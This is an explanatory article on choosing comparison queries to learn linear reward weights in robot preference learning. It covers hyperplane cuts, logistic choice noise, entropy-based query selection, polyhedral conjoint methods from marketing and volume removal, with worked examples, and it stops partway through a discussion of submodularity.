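# Choosing Comparison Queries to Learn Linear Reward Weights

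## How one comparison cuts the space of reward weights

Active preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants through a series of comparisons. The robot shows two possible behaviours, the person picks the better one, and an algorithm uses the answer to narrow down a reward function, which is a rule that scores every behaviour. The robot then tries to get the highest score it can. The method is called "active" because the algorithm looks for the pair whose answer will be most informative, rather than showing random pairs.

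Roboticists turned to comparisons because people find the alternatives difficult. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of a many-jointed arm or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and even to say how much reward a motion deserves. Demonstrations can also mislead, since people may not want a robot to act as they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites findings that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Picking the better of two options is easier, but each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so it is important to choose the comparisons well.

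### A reward with two features

Take a robot car on a highway, and suppose that its passenger cares about two things, speed and clearance from other cars. A trajectory, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions: where the car is at each moment, and how it steers and accelerates. The feature vector Φ(ξ) reduces that sequence to a few numbers, here the average speed and the smallest distance to another car, each in some convenient unit. The reward weights w = (w₁, w₂) say how much each feature counts, and the reward of the trajectory is the weighted sum

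w·Φ(ξ) = w₁ × speed + w₂ × clearance.

The algorithm takes the features as given and has to learn the weights. Real experiments use a few more features. For example, the driving simulator of Bıyık and colleagues uses four: speed, heading angle, distance from the centre of the lane and minimum distance to other vehicles.

A passenger may like speed up to a point and dislike it beyond that, which a weighted sum can't represent if speed itself is the only speed feature. Designers can often solve this problem by adding features. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, had people teach a simulated robot where to put a cup, a fork and a knife around a plate. They gave each object three features: its two coordinates and the negative of its squared distance from the plate. With these features, a linear reward can peak at any chosen spot.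 The linear form is still standard in 2026, and most methods for choosing queries rely on it.

A query is a pair of trajectories, ξA and ξB. If the passenger prefers A and makes no mistakes, A must have the higher reward:

w·Φ(ξA) > w·Φ(ξB), and therefore w·(Φ(ξA) − Φ(ξB)) > 0.

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) write ψ for the difference Φ(ξA) − Φ(ξB), so the answer "A" means w·ψ > 0 and the answer "B" means w·ψ < 0. With two features, the possible weights can be plotted with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other. The weights with w·ψ = 0 then form a straight line at right angles to ψ (a plane if there are three features, a hyperplane if there are more). This line cuts the space in two, and the answer "A" keeps the side ψ points towards and discards the other.

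Every such line passes through the origin, because w = 0 gives w·ψ = 0 for any ψ, so no choice of trajectories can shift the line sideways. A shift would require a constant term in the inequality, but any constant that the reward adds to both trajectories cancels in the subtraction.

If w satisfies w·ψ > 0, then so do 2w and w/10, so passengers with weights (2, 1) and (20, 10) give the same answer to every question. Error-free answers can therefore determine only the direction of w, which is the rate at which the passenger would trade speed for clearance. Researchers constrain the length of w instead of trying to learn it. Bıyık and Sadigh require ‖w‖ ≤ 1, which confines w to a ball. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) impose the same bound in *CRED* and give uniqueness as the reason, although a ball that contains w also contains w/2. Mirenzi and Admoni fix the length at 1, which leaves one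 point for each direction.

### Three answers on a circle

With two features and ‖w‖ = 1, the possible weights form a circle, and an angle identifies each of them. At 0° the passenger cares only about speed, at 90° only about clearance, and at 45° about both equally. Angles below zero describe passengers who prefer to pass close to other cars. Before the first question, any angle is possible. Suppose the passenger then answers three questions and picks A each time.

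| ψ (speed, clearance) | How A differs from B | Angles still possible | Share of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | one unit faster, one unit less clearance | −135° to 45° | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | one unit faster, one unit more clearance | −45° to 45° | 1/4 |
| (0, 1) | same speed, one unit more clearance | 0° to 45° | 1/8 |

The answer about (1, −1) shows only that w₁ exceeds w₂. The remaining half circle still includes weights for passengers who dislike speed but dislike clearance even more. The three answers together show that both features count in favour of a trajectory and that a unit of speed counts for more than a unit of clearance. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes the same process for any number of features, in which each answer defines a feasible subset of the weights and the algorithm keeps the intersection of these subsets. Software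 can do this with a linear program, a standard routine for finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a linear program for noiseless preferences, with a tolerance of 0.0001 to make each inequality strict.

The car's next query should split the remaining arc, from 0° to 45°, in half. The cut must then run through 22.5°, which requires a pair with ψ close to (1, −2.4). With this pair, the car is asking the passenger whether one more unit of speed is worth 2.4 units of clearance. The car would learn nothing from a pair with ψ = (1, 0), where A is faster and the clearance is the same, because every passenger whose weights lie in this arc picks A.

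### When people answer wrongly

People make most of their mistakes when the options are close. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, by asking its passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1. The question splits the range in half, but the passenger cannot tell the two speeds apart, so a hard cut would permanently discard half of the weights based on an essentially random answer.

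The usual remedy is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the answer a matter of probability:

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

When w·ψ = 0, the passenger picks A half the time. When w·ψ = 0.2, they pick A 55 per cent of the time and go against their own weights the other 45 per cent. When w·ψ = 3, they pick A 95 per cent of the time and go against their weights about 5 per cent of the time.

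Under this model an answer makes some weights less probable without ruling any out. The algorithm starts from a prior, a probability distribution p(w) that usually treats all the allowed weights alike. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule,

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w).

The update multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The resulting posterior serves as the prior for the next question. Bıyık and colleagues assume that an answer depends only on the current query and on w, so the factors from successive answers multiply. The posterior has no convenient formula, so programs usually represent it with a large set of sampled weight vectors.

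When two candidates lie on opposite sides of the cut, an answer shifts the odds between them more if they are farther from it. Suppose they start out equally probable and equally far from the cut, so that one has w·ψ = x and the other w·ψ = −x. If the passenger picks A, the odds in favour of the first candidate become exp(x) to 1. That is 1.22 to 1 when x = 0.2 and 20 to 1 when x = 3. It would take fifteen answers at x = 0.2, all favouring the same candidate, to build up the odds that one answer gives at x = 3.

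On the circle, the logistic model replaces the hard cut with a gradual change. After the passenger picks A for ψ = (1, −1), the model gives a factor of 0.80 to weights at −45°, 0.50 to weights on the line at 45°, and 0.20 to weights at 135°. About 30 per cent of the probability stays on the side that the hard cut would have ruled out.

The length of w, which cannot be inferred from error-free answers, now affects the predicted answers. Doubling w doubles every w·ψ and so makes the modelled person more consistent. A vector near the centre of the ball ‖w‖ ≤ 1 describes somebody who answers almost at random. The units of the features have a similar effect. If ‖w‖ = 1 and ψ = (1, −1), w·ψ cannot exceed 1.41, so the predicted error rate is at least about 20 per cent, however strongly the passenger feels. Halving the units of both features can reduce that rate to about 6 per cent for the same passenger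 and the same two trajectories.

Researchers therefore have to decide how noisy they think people are. Bıyık multiplies the rewards by a rationality coefficient, and a larger coefficient means fewer mistakes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* rescales the true reward in its simulations until the average preference probability is 0.9, which makes the noise comparable across tasks. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own coefficient, on the grounds that people attend to some features and overlook others. A coefficient of zero removes a feature from the choice. If the two trajectories differ only in features that the person ignores, the answer gives no information about w.

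### Measuring what the answers have taught

Entropy measures how uncertain the posterior still is. For a finite set of candidates it is

H(w) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. (For a continuous range of weights an integral replaces the sum, and it is the change in entropy that carries meaning.) Eight equally probable candidates have an entropy of 3 bits, and one certain candidate has an entropy of 0. Each of the three error-free answers on the circle halved what was left, so each was worth one bit, and together they lowered the entropy by three. Mirenzi and Admoni count cuts in this way because bits add up from one answer to the next. An answer that removes three quarters of the remaining weights is worth two bits.

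The algorithm has to choose a comparison before the passenger answers, so it can't rely on getting the more informative answer. If a cut leaves three quarters of the probability on one side and a quarter on the other, the passenger's answer will provide two bits a quarter of the time and only 0.42 bits the rest of the time, for an average of 0.81 bits. An even split always provides one bit, which is the highest average any cut can achieve.

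Noise in the answers further reduces the information gained from a comparison. The two mirror-image candidates start with one bit of uncertainty between them. An answer removes 0.72 bits when w·ψ = ±3 but only 0.007 bits when w·ψ = ±0.2, about a hundredth as much, even though both questions split the candidates evenly.

Low entropy means that the posterior has narrowed, but it could have narrowed around the wrong weights. To check for that, researchers run simulations in which they choose the true weights themselves, and then compute the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true vector:

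alignment = (w_true · w_learned) / (‖w_true‖ ‖w_learned‖).

An alignment of 1 means two weight vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. On the circle, the midpoint of the final arc is 22.5°. If the true weights lie anywhere in that arc, their alignment with the midpoint is at least 0.92.

Papers differ in what they use as the learned vector when they compute alignment. Bıyık and Sadigh use the posterior mean. Bıyık and colleagues compute the cosine for every sample and average the results, and Mirenzi and Admoni do the same and explain why. Suppose the true weights lie at −45° and the passenger has answered only the question about (1, −1). The mean of the remaining half circle points at −45°, so its alignment is 1, even though half of all directions are still possible. Averaging the cosine over the half circle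 gives 0.64. Alignment figures are therefore not directly comparable between papers that compute them differently.

Learning the weights takes more questions when there are more features. In many dimensions, the share of the sphere close to the true direction shrinks exponentially as features are added, so the number of halvings needed to reach it grows in proportion to the number of features. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations with 10 to 30 features, a learner that always chose the question that gave the most even split needed about 1.6 answers per feature to reach an average alignment of 0.8.

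### The cuts a robot can make

Those simulations drew their cuts directly from the sphere, without checking that any two trajectories would produce them. A real robot can choose ψ only by choosing two trajectories, and it has to be able to carry out both. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues enforced this restriction by generating only queries that obey the system's dynamics, the physical rules for how it moves in response to steering and acceleration.

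The restriction can be severe. If traffic is so dense that every extra unit of speed reduces the car's clearance by exactly one unit, any two trajectories give a ψ along the line of (1, −1), and every question repeats the cut at 45°. However many questions the passenger answers, the answers will not determine whether they value clearance at all. A question with ψ along (1, 1) or (0, 1) requires a gap in the traffic. Tung and colleagues conclude that the surroundings deserve as much design as the trajectories, and let their algorithm alter the terrain or move the objects on a table. In most other work the surroundings stay fixed, and the algorithm searches the pairs of trajectories that the robot can produce for the one with the most useful cut. Researchers have defined "useful" in several ways.

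## Earlier work on choosing the next comparison in marketing and statistics

Market researchers were choosing comparisons adaptively more than a decade before roboticists did. Their technique, conjoint analysis, uses a customer's reactions to whole products to estimate how much the customer values each feature. In the choice-based version, a respondent sees two or more product descriptions and picks one. Marketing researchers usually model a product's value as a weighted sum of its features and call the weights "partworths". A product description then corresponds to a trajectory's feature vector, and a choice between two products cuts the space of weights just as a choice between two trajectories does.

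In the early 2000s, most surveys gave every respondent the same questions or used pretest data to tune the questions to the average customer. Online surveys made it possible to compute each question from the respondent's own earlier answers. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (2003), Toubia, Simester and colleagues chose questions to shrink the set of weights consistent with those answers as fast as possible. Respondents had to say which of two products they preferred and how strongly. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), Toubia, Hauser and Simester adapted the method to surveys in which respondents only had to choose a product.

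### A polyhedron of possible weights

Suppose the passenger in the robot car cares about speed, clearance and smoothness, and likes more of each. All three weights are then positive, and since their overall scale is arbitrary, we can make them sum to 100, so the possible weights form a triangle. A comparison still cuts the three-dimensional weight space along a plane through the origin, but that plane meets the triangle in a straight line, which can cross the triangle anywhere. Each error-free answer rules out the weights on one side of the line. After several answers, the remaining region is a polygon, or a polyhedron if there are more features.

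Toubia and colleagues set out four criteria for the next question. Neither product should be better in every respect, because everybody would choose that product. The cut should pass through the remaining region, so that either answer removes part of it. A cut through the middle of the region always meets both criteria, so the choice of question depends on the other two, choice balance and postchoice symmetry.

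Choice balance means that each answer should be about equally likely. If all the weights in the region are equally probable, the chance of an answer is the share of the region that it would keep. A cut that divides the region into shares π and 1 − π therefore leaves, on average, a share of

π² + (1 − π)².

This is 0.5 for an even cut, 0.625 when three quarters of the region is on one side, and 0.82 when nine tenths is.

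Postchoice symmetry concerns the shape of the region left after an answer. If the current region is a rectangle 8 units long and 1 unit wide, halving it along its length leaves a strip 8 by 0.5, while halving it across its length leaves a block 4 by 1. The greatest distance between two points falls from 8.06 units to 8.02 in the strip and 4.12 in the block. The lengthwise cut narrows the region in the direction that earlier answers had already narrowed. Toubia and colleagues therefore cut at right angles to the longest axis, and roboticists later applied the same rule to the widest direction of a posterior.

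### Finding the centre

In 1960 Branko Grünbaum published a theorem that limits how unevenly a cut through the centroid, or centre of mass, can divide a convex region, which is one without dents or holes. Each side has at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 per cent, in any number of dimensions. (In two dimensions, the smaller side has at least 4/9 of the area.) An error-free answer to a question that makes such a cut removes at least 37 per cent of the remaining volume, so ten such answers leave at most about 1 per cent of the original.

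The 2004 method uses the region's analytic centre instead of its centroid, which is slow to compute in many dimensions. The analytic centre is the point that maximises the product of the distances to the region's faces, and a computer can find it quickly. The 37 per cent guarantee does not apply to this point. The region's longest axis is also slow to compute, because finding the longest line inside a polyhedron means comparing all its corners, and the number of corners grows very quickly as features are added. Toubia and colleagues instead fit an ellipsoid around the analytic centre and use the ellipsoid's longest axis, which requires only a standard eigenvalue calculation.

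The algorithm must then find two real products that produce the cut. It follows the longest axis to the boundary of the region in both directions and treats the two end points as imaginary customers. For each one, it picks the best product among those that a customer at the analytic centre would value at no more than some amount M. Both products nearly reach this limit, so the customer at the centre would be almost indifferent between them, and the cut passes close to the centre. Each imaginary customer prefers their own product, so the two ends of the axis fall on opposite sides of the cut. If the two products are identical, the algorithm draws a new M at random and tries again.

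A balanced question can be easy to answer. The algorithm can't predict which product the respondent will choose, but the respondent is indifferent only if their weights lie on the cut. Toubia and colleagues concluded that choice balance was unlikely to tire people. Their argument is strongest early in the questionnaire. Once the region is small, all the weights in it lie near any cut through its centre, so the respondent is nearly indifferent.

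### Accurate and inaccurate respondents

Toubia and colleagues asked 1,000 simulated respondents 16 questions each, with four products per question. They varied how accurately the respondents answered and how much their tastes differed. They compared the polyhedral questions with random questions, a fixed balanced design, and questions tuned to the average customer. The table gives the error in the estimated weights as a multiple of the average size of a weight. The estimates come from hierarchical Bayes, a statistical method that uses all respondents' answers to improve the estimate for each one.

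| Questions | Accurate answers, varied tastes | Accurate answers, similar tastes | Noisy answers, varied tastes | Noisy answers, similar tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedral | 0.570 | 0.418 | 0.928 | 1.033 |
| Random | 0.595 | 0.446 | 0.892 | 1.027 |
| Fixed design | 0.815 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.964 |
| Tuned to the average | 0.611 | 0.769 | 0.883 | 1.018 |

The polyhedral questions did best when respondents answered accurately, although they beat random questions by only 4 to 6 per cent. When answers were noisy, they did slightly worse than random ones. When the estimate for each respondent was instead the analytic centre, based only on that respondent's answers, the polyhedral questions reduced the error by a third compared with random questions, provided the answers were accurate. This second comparison is closer to the situation of a robot that has one user and no data from anybody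 else.

The method also worked with real people. A business school used it to ask 354 potential students 12 four-option questions about the design of an executive programme. If the questions were balanced, an estimate from the answers so far should have predicted a quarter of the remaining answers, no better than chance, and the results matched this almost exactly. The school used only one way of choosing questions, so the study could not show whether another would have done worse.

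In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) explained why the earlier polyhedral method does poorly with noisy answers. A single wrong answer removes the part of the region that contains the true weights, and later answers can move the estimate to the edge of the remaining region but not past it. They instead assumed that a respondent picks the truly preferred product with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the others at random. As with the logistic choice model, no answer then rules out any weights. The posterior becomes a mixture of overlapping polyhedra, one for each subset of the answers that might be correct. There are 65,536 such subsets after 16 questions, so the program works through the most probable ones until it runs out of time.

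The 2007 simulations generated answers from a logistic model, which breaks the assumption of a fixed error probability, but allowing for errors still helped. The new questions did significantly better than the old polyhedral ones in nine of 16 combinations of respondents and estimation methods, and significantly worse in none.

A field test with 2,255 wine drinkers gave weaker support. Each participant answered two sets of questions, chosen by different methods, and later ranked six cases of wine. Most had a chance of winning one. In Australia and New Zealand, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.48 with the error-tolerant polyhedral questions and 0.45 with questions tuned to the average customer. In the United States, the figures were 0.30 and 0.29. The difference over all the panels fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

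### Making the cuts reliable

There is no proof that the 2004 algorithm's polyhedra shrink to a single point, even when every answer is correct. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, trace this to the step that turns the desired cut into two products. The difference between the best products for the two imaginary customers may not point along the longest axis. The actual cut can therefore be tilted, and several cuts in a row can be nearly parallel and barely narrow the polyhedron in some direction.

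Wei and colleagues reverse the order of the steps. They first fix a set of cuts at right angles to one another, one for each free weight, all through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the region. They then solve for the feature differences that produce exactly these cuts. If there are N weights with a fixed sum, N − 1 are free, and each round of N − 1 answers multiplies the radius of the ball by at most

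√(1 − 1/(N − 1)).

The region must therefore shrink to the true weights, though the guaranteed pace is slow. With ten weights, a round takes nine questions and is certain to reduce the radius by only about 6 per cent, so guaranteeing a tenfold reduction takes 40 rounds, or 360 questions. Actual progress can be much faster. If the region were a cube and the cuts ran parallel to its faces, each round would halve every side, and 36 questions would be enough. In Wei and colleagues' numerical experiments, their method converged about as well as the 2004 algorithm. The proof assumes error-free answers and products whose features can take any values the algorithm asks for.

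Tilted cuts also arise when the function being learned isn't linear. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, learn how much a person values different sums of money by asking them to choose between lotteries. They approximate this utility curve with straight segments and treat the rise over each segment as an unknown weight. The approximation error can tilt the cuts, so the algorithm adds a breakpoint to the curve at each new payoff a lottery introduces. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, extend the same kind of cut to prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

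### Choosing questions by entropy

The polyhedral rules are heuristics, and none of this work shows that following them question by question makes the best use of a limited number of questions. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, proved a result of this kind for a simple model of error. They measure a question by its information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the weights from hearing the answer:

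information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)].

The expectation averages over the possible answers, weighted by their current probabilities. "Entropy pursuit" is the policy of always asking the question with the largest information gain.

The model assumes that a person with weights w has a true preference between the options and reports it correctly with a fixed probability. Let ε be the probability of an error between two options, u the share of the posterior on the side of the cut that favours A, and h(p) the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Information gain is symmetric: the answer tells as much about the weights as the weights would tell about the answer. It therefore also equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the weights were known. The person says "A" with probability u(1 − ε) + (1 − u)ε, and somebody who knew the weights would still be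 unsure whether the person had made an error, so

information gain = h(u(1 − ε) + (1 − u)ε) − h(ε).

The formula depends on the question only through u. The number of features, the earlier answers and the shape of the posterior matter only because they affect how the cut divides the probability.

The gain is largest when u = 1/2, where it equals 1 − h(ε). Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity, because the person acts like a noisy telephone line that can carry only so much per use. In their main simulation, Pallone and colleagues assumed that people give their true preference 70 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random. With two options, half of the random choices are also right, so 85 per cent of all answers are correct. The capacity is then

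1 − h(0.15) = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits.

An error rate of 15 per cent thus destroys more than 60 per cent of the information in a perfectly balanced question. Uneven splits reduce it further:

| Posterior on the two sides of the cut | Gain without errors (bits) | Gain when 85% of answers are right (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

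A question that splits the posterior slightly unevenly is nearly as good as one that splits it in half, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the departure from an even split. This is useful when the algorithm must choose from a finite list and no question on it splits the posterior exactly in half.

Pallone and colleagues showed that a greedy policy, which chooses the best next question without looking further ahead, is optimal here if the ideal split is always available. In many other problems, greedy policies do badly because a weaker first step can set up stronger later ones. Here, no question can yield more information than the capacity on average, so K questions can't yield more than K times the capacity. A greedy policy that finds the ideal split every time reaches this limit, so planning ahead can't improve on it. At 0.39 bits per answer, it takes about eight answers to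 learn three bits, compared with three error-free answers on the circle.

### When the ideal split exists

Pallone and colleagues used halfspace depth, a concept from statistics, to work out which splits are possible. The depth of the origin, δ, is the smallest share of the posterior that any cut through the origin can leave on one side. If the posterior is continuous and the algorithm can create feature differences in any direction, it can achieve every split from δ to 1 − δ and no others.

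An even split is always in this range. Rotating any cut half a turn about the origin swaps its two sides, so a side that started with 30 per cent of the posterior ends with 70 per cent. Since the share changes smoothly, it must pass through 50 per cent on the way. Depth restricts the choice of cut only when the ideal split is uneven, which happens if people make one kind of error more often than the other. If the posterior is symmetric about the origin, as it usually is before the first question, δ = 1/2 and every cut gives an even split, so no cut can achieve an ideal split of 60 to 40.

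For a robot, the harder condition to meet is being able to create any feature difference. In the dense traffic described earlier, every possible question repeated the cut at 45°. The first answer from a passenger who is right 85 per cent of the time would provide 0.39 bits, but it would leave 85 per cent of the posterior on one side of the cut, so asking again would provide only 0.21 bits. The car could not gain more than one bit in total, however often it asked, because the answers only indicate which side of a single line the weights lie on. The greedy policy would still pick the best available question each time, but its information gain would fall far below the capacity.

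Even when every split is available, entropy does not measure the shape of the remaining region, which postchoice symmetry was meant to control. Either cut of the 8-by-1 rectangle provides exactly one bit. Ten error-free lengthwise cuts would provide ten bits and leave a strip about a thousandth of a unit wide but still 8 units long. The algorithm would then have a very precise estimate of one combination of the weights but no new information about another.

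### Predicting the next choice

Pallone and colleagues also considered misclassification error, a more practical measure of learning. It is the probability of wrongly predicting the person's true preference in a new, randomly chosen comparison. They compared entropy pursuit with a policy that always picks the question expected to reduce this error most. They simulated readers choosing among 13,108 physics papers from 2014, each represented by a short feature vector from a topic model. At each step, both policies chose a question from the combinations of 15 randomly drawn papers.

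The two policies performed almost equally well on both measures, across different levels of noise and prior knowledge, but entropy pursuit needed much less computation. Fifteen papers make 105 pairs, and the misclassification policy has to evaluate each possible question against each possible test, or about 11,000 combinations. With the same amount of computation, entropy pursuit could have searched all the pairs among 149 papers. Pallone and colleagues recommend entropy pursuit for this reason.

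The support for that recommendation comes mostly from the simulations. Pallone and colleagues proved a lower limit on misclassification error that falls as the answers provide more information, so a large reduction in error requires a reduction in entropy. But all their experiments used tests that offer a choice between two options, and for such tests the limit is never above zero, so it rules nothing out. The proof also does not show that reducing entropy is enough to reduce the error.

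The best number of options to show differed between the two measures. If the error model stays the same, showing more options always reduces entropy faster. But misclassification error fell faster with pairs than with triples when answers were noisy or the prior was already informative. When answers were very noisy, neither policy learned anything useful from triples. Pallone and colleagues call pairwise comparisons "robust and reliable".

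### Close calls

The assumption that causes the most trouble for trajectories is the fixed error rate. It implies that a person who is right 85 per cent of the time is equally reliable when one option is far better and when the two are almost the same. Only the direction of the difference vector ψ matters, because it alone determines the cut. Under the logistic choice model, the length of ψ matters too. In the earlier example with two mirror-image candidates, both questions split the posterior evenly, but one provided about a hundred times as much information as the other. The fixed-error formula and the rule of choice balance both give the two questions the same score. When errors depend on w·ψ, the information gain no longer depends on u alone, and the proof that greedy choice is optimal no longer applies.

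In marketing, Toubia and colleagues suggested in 2007 that the error rate might depend on how close the options were, but they left the idea for later work. They also noted that under a logistic model the most informative choice questions are nearly, but not perfectly, balanced. A fixed error rate is a more reasonable approximation for products than for trajectories, because two different wines must differ by at least one whole feature, such as the region or the type of closure. Trajectories vary continuously, so a robot can easily produce pairs as close as the two merging speeds that the passenger could not tell apart.

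## Volume removal for robot trajectories, 2017

A company can usually choose a product's features one by one, but a robot can't choose a trajectory's features this way. A car's average speed and clearance both depend on how it steers and accelerates over several seconds while other cars move around it. The 2017 method of Sadigh and colleagues therefore searches over the car's controls to generate two new trajectories for each question. It keeps a probability distribution over a continuous range of weights. Sadigh and colleagues considered these continuous queries, set among other moving agents, a novel part of their work.

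Bıyık and Sadigh list what the algorithm can vary in a question: the starting state x⁰, the actions u_R of the other vehicles, and two control sequences, u_A and u_B, for the passenger's car. A simulator runs each control sequence through the system's dynamics,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), u_R(t)),

from the same start and in the same traffic, so the passenger compares two ways of driving in one situation. The choice of situation matters because, as Sadigh and colleagues point out, the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training. If there is never another car nearby, the passenger's answers can't show how much clearance is worth.

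### Volume as probability mass

To search for a good question, the algorithm needs a way to score one. Volume removal uses the Bayesian update but leaves out the final rescaling. The posterior starts with a mass of 1, and after the answer "A" the mass that remains is the average of P(A | w) over that posterior, so the answer removes

1 − E[P(A | w)] = E[1 − P(A | w)].

"Volume" here means the mass of this unnormalised posterior. It matches the everyday meaning only if the passenger never makes mistakes and all the remaining weights are equally probable. In that case, P(A | w) is 1 on one side of the cut and 0 on the other, and the volume removed is the share of the region that the answer rules out.

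The algorithm can't know which answer it will get, so it scores a question by the answer that would remove less:

maximise over x⁰, u_R, u_A, u_B: min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }.

Suppose the posterior consists of four equally probable weight vectors on the circle, at 0°, 15°, 30° and 45°. The table compares two possible questions under the logistic choice model.

| | ψ = (1, −2.4) | ψ = (1, 0) |
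|---|---|---|
| P(A) for weights at 0° | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| P(A) for weights at 15° | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| P(A) for weights at 30° | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| P(A) for weights at 45° | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Volume removed if the answer is "A" | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Volume removed if the answer is "B" | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Score (the smaller of the two) | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The algorithm would therefore ask the first question.

The two removed volumes always sum to 1, because the volume that "A" removes equals the probability that the passenger would have said "B". The score is therefore at most 0.5, which it reaches when the two answers are equally likely. This is the choice balance of the polyhedral questionnaires, applied to the predicted probabilities of the answers instead of shares of a region.

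Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, average the removed volume over the possible answers instead of taking the smaller value. If the passenger says "A" with probability p, this average is 2p(1 − p). Like the smaller value, it is largest when p is 0.5 and falls as the answers become less balanced. Bıyık proves that the two versions select the same pair.

### From sampled weights to a new question

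At the start of each round, the program uses a Metropolis algorithm to sample weight vectors from the posterior. The algorithm takes a random walk through the space of weights. At each step, it proposes a small move and computes the ratio of the posterior at the new point to the posterior at the old one. It always accepts a move to a more probable point, and accepts a move to a less probable point with probability equal to the ratio. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability. Because the algorithm uses only ratios, the program doesn't need to compute the constant that would make the posterior sum to 1. Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 samples with an adaptive version, which adjusts its proposed moves based on the points it has already visited.

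The program then holds these samples fixed and searches for the controls with the highest score. Changing the controls changes the trajectories, which in turn changes the features, ψ, and the predicted answer of each sampled w. If the car can steer and accelerate at ten moments, the two trajectories alone involve 40 adjustable numbers. Bıyık and Sadigh use a quasi-Newton method, which starts from a guess and improves it using the slope of the score and an estimate of the curvature based on the slopes already measured.

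Once the passenger has picked a trajectory, the program updates the posterior and draws new samples for the next round.

### A simpler formula for the answers

The Metropolis walk has to evaluate the posterior thousands of times, so a simpler formula for the answers saves work. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, give the approximation and refer to the 2017 paper for its details. Let I be +1 if the passenger picks A and −1 if they pick B. The approximation is then

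P(I | w) ≈ min(1, exp(I w·ψ)).

| I w·ψ | Logistic model | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 |

Weights that agree with the answer get a factor of 1. For weights that disagree, the factor falls exponentially with the size of the disagreement. The approximation is at most twice the logistic value, and it gives the same odds between two mirror-image candidates, exp(x) to 1. Unlike the logistic function, it doesn't distinguish weights that slightly favour the chosen trajectory from weights that strongly favour it.

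If the prior is uniform, the approximate posterior is constant and highest over the weights that agree with every answer. This is the same region that would remain if the answers were assumed to be error-free. Outside it, the probability of w is proportional to exp(−D), where D is the sum of |w·ψ| over the answers that w contradicts.

This posterior is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. The logarithm of each factor is flat on one side of the cut and a straight slope on the other, and adding such functions can't create a second peak. This helps the Metropolis walk, which could stay near one peak for a long time and miss another if a deep valley separated them. Bıyık says the approximation makes efficient sampling possible because it is log-concave and always has a maximum of 1. But the logistic formula is log-concave too, so any advantage must come from the simpler calculation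 and the known maximum.

The approximation makes a bigger difference if the program also uses it to score questions. When the two trajectories are identical, both answers get a factor of 1, so neither removes any volume and the score is 0. Under the exact logistic model, the same useless pair scores 0.5, the highest possible score. Researchers later identified this flaw.

### How far a greedy choice can fall behind

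The algorithm is greedy, meaning it looks only one question ahead. Bıyık notes that finding the best adaptive sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so no known method finds it efficiently for large problems. Pallone and colleagues could prove that greedy choice was optimal because they assumed a fixed error rate. Sadigh and colleagues instead proved a limit on how far their algorithm can fall behind the best strategy.

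The proof relies on submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) give the example of sensors monitoring an area, where a new sensor adds more coverage when there are few sensors than when there are many. They extend the idea to decisions that depend on earlier results, calling a quantity adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a given step never increases as more results come in. They prove that the probability mass that answers rule out has this property.

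The circle gives an example. Asked first, the question with ψ = (1, −1) removes half of the circle. Now suppose the passenger has already picked A for (1, 1) and (0, 1), which leaves the angles from 0° to 135°. The answer "A" to the question about (1, −1) would remove a quarter of the original circle and has a probability of one third. The answer "B" would remove an eighth and has a probability of two thirds. The expected removal is therefore one sixth of the original circle, down from one half. (The comparison works only if the mass is left unnormalised, since rescaling after each answer would hide the decline.)

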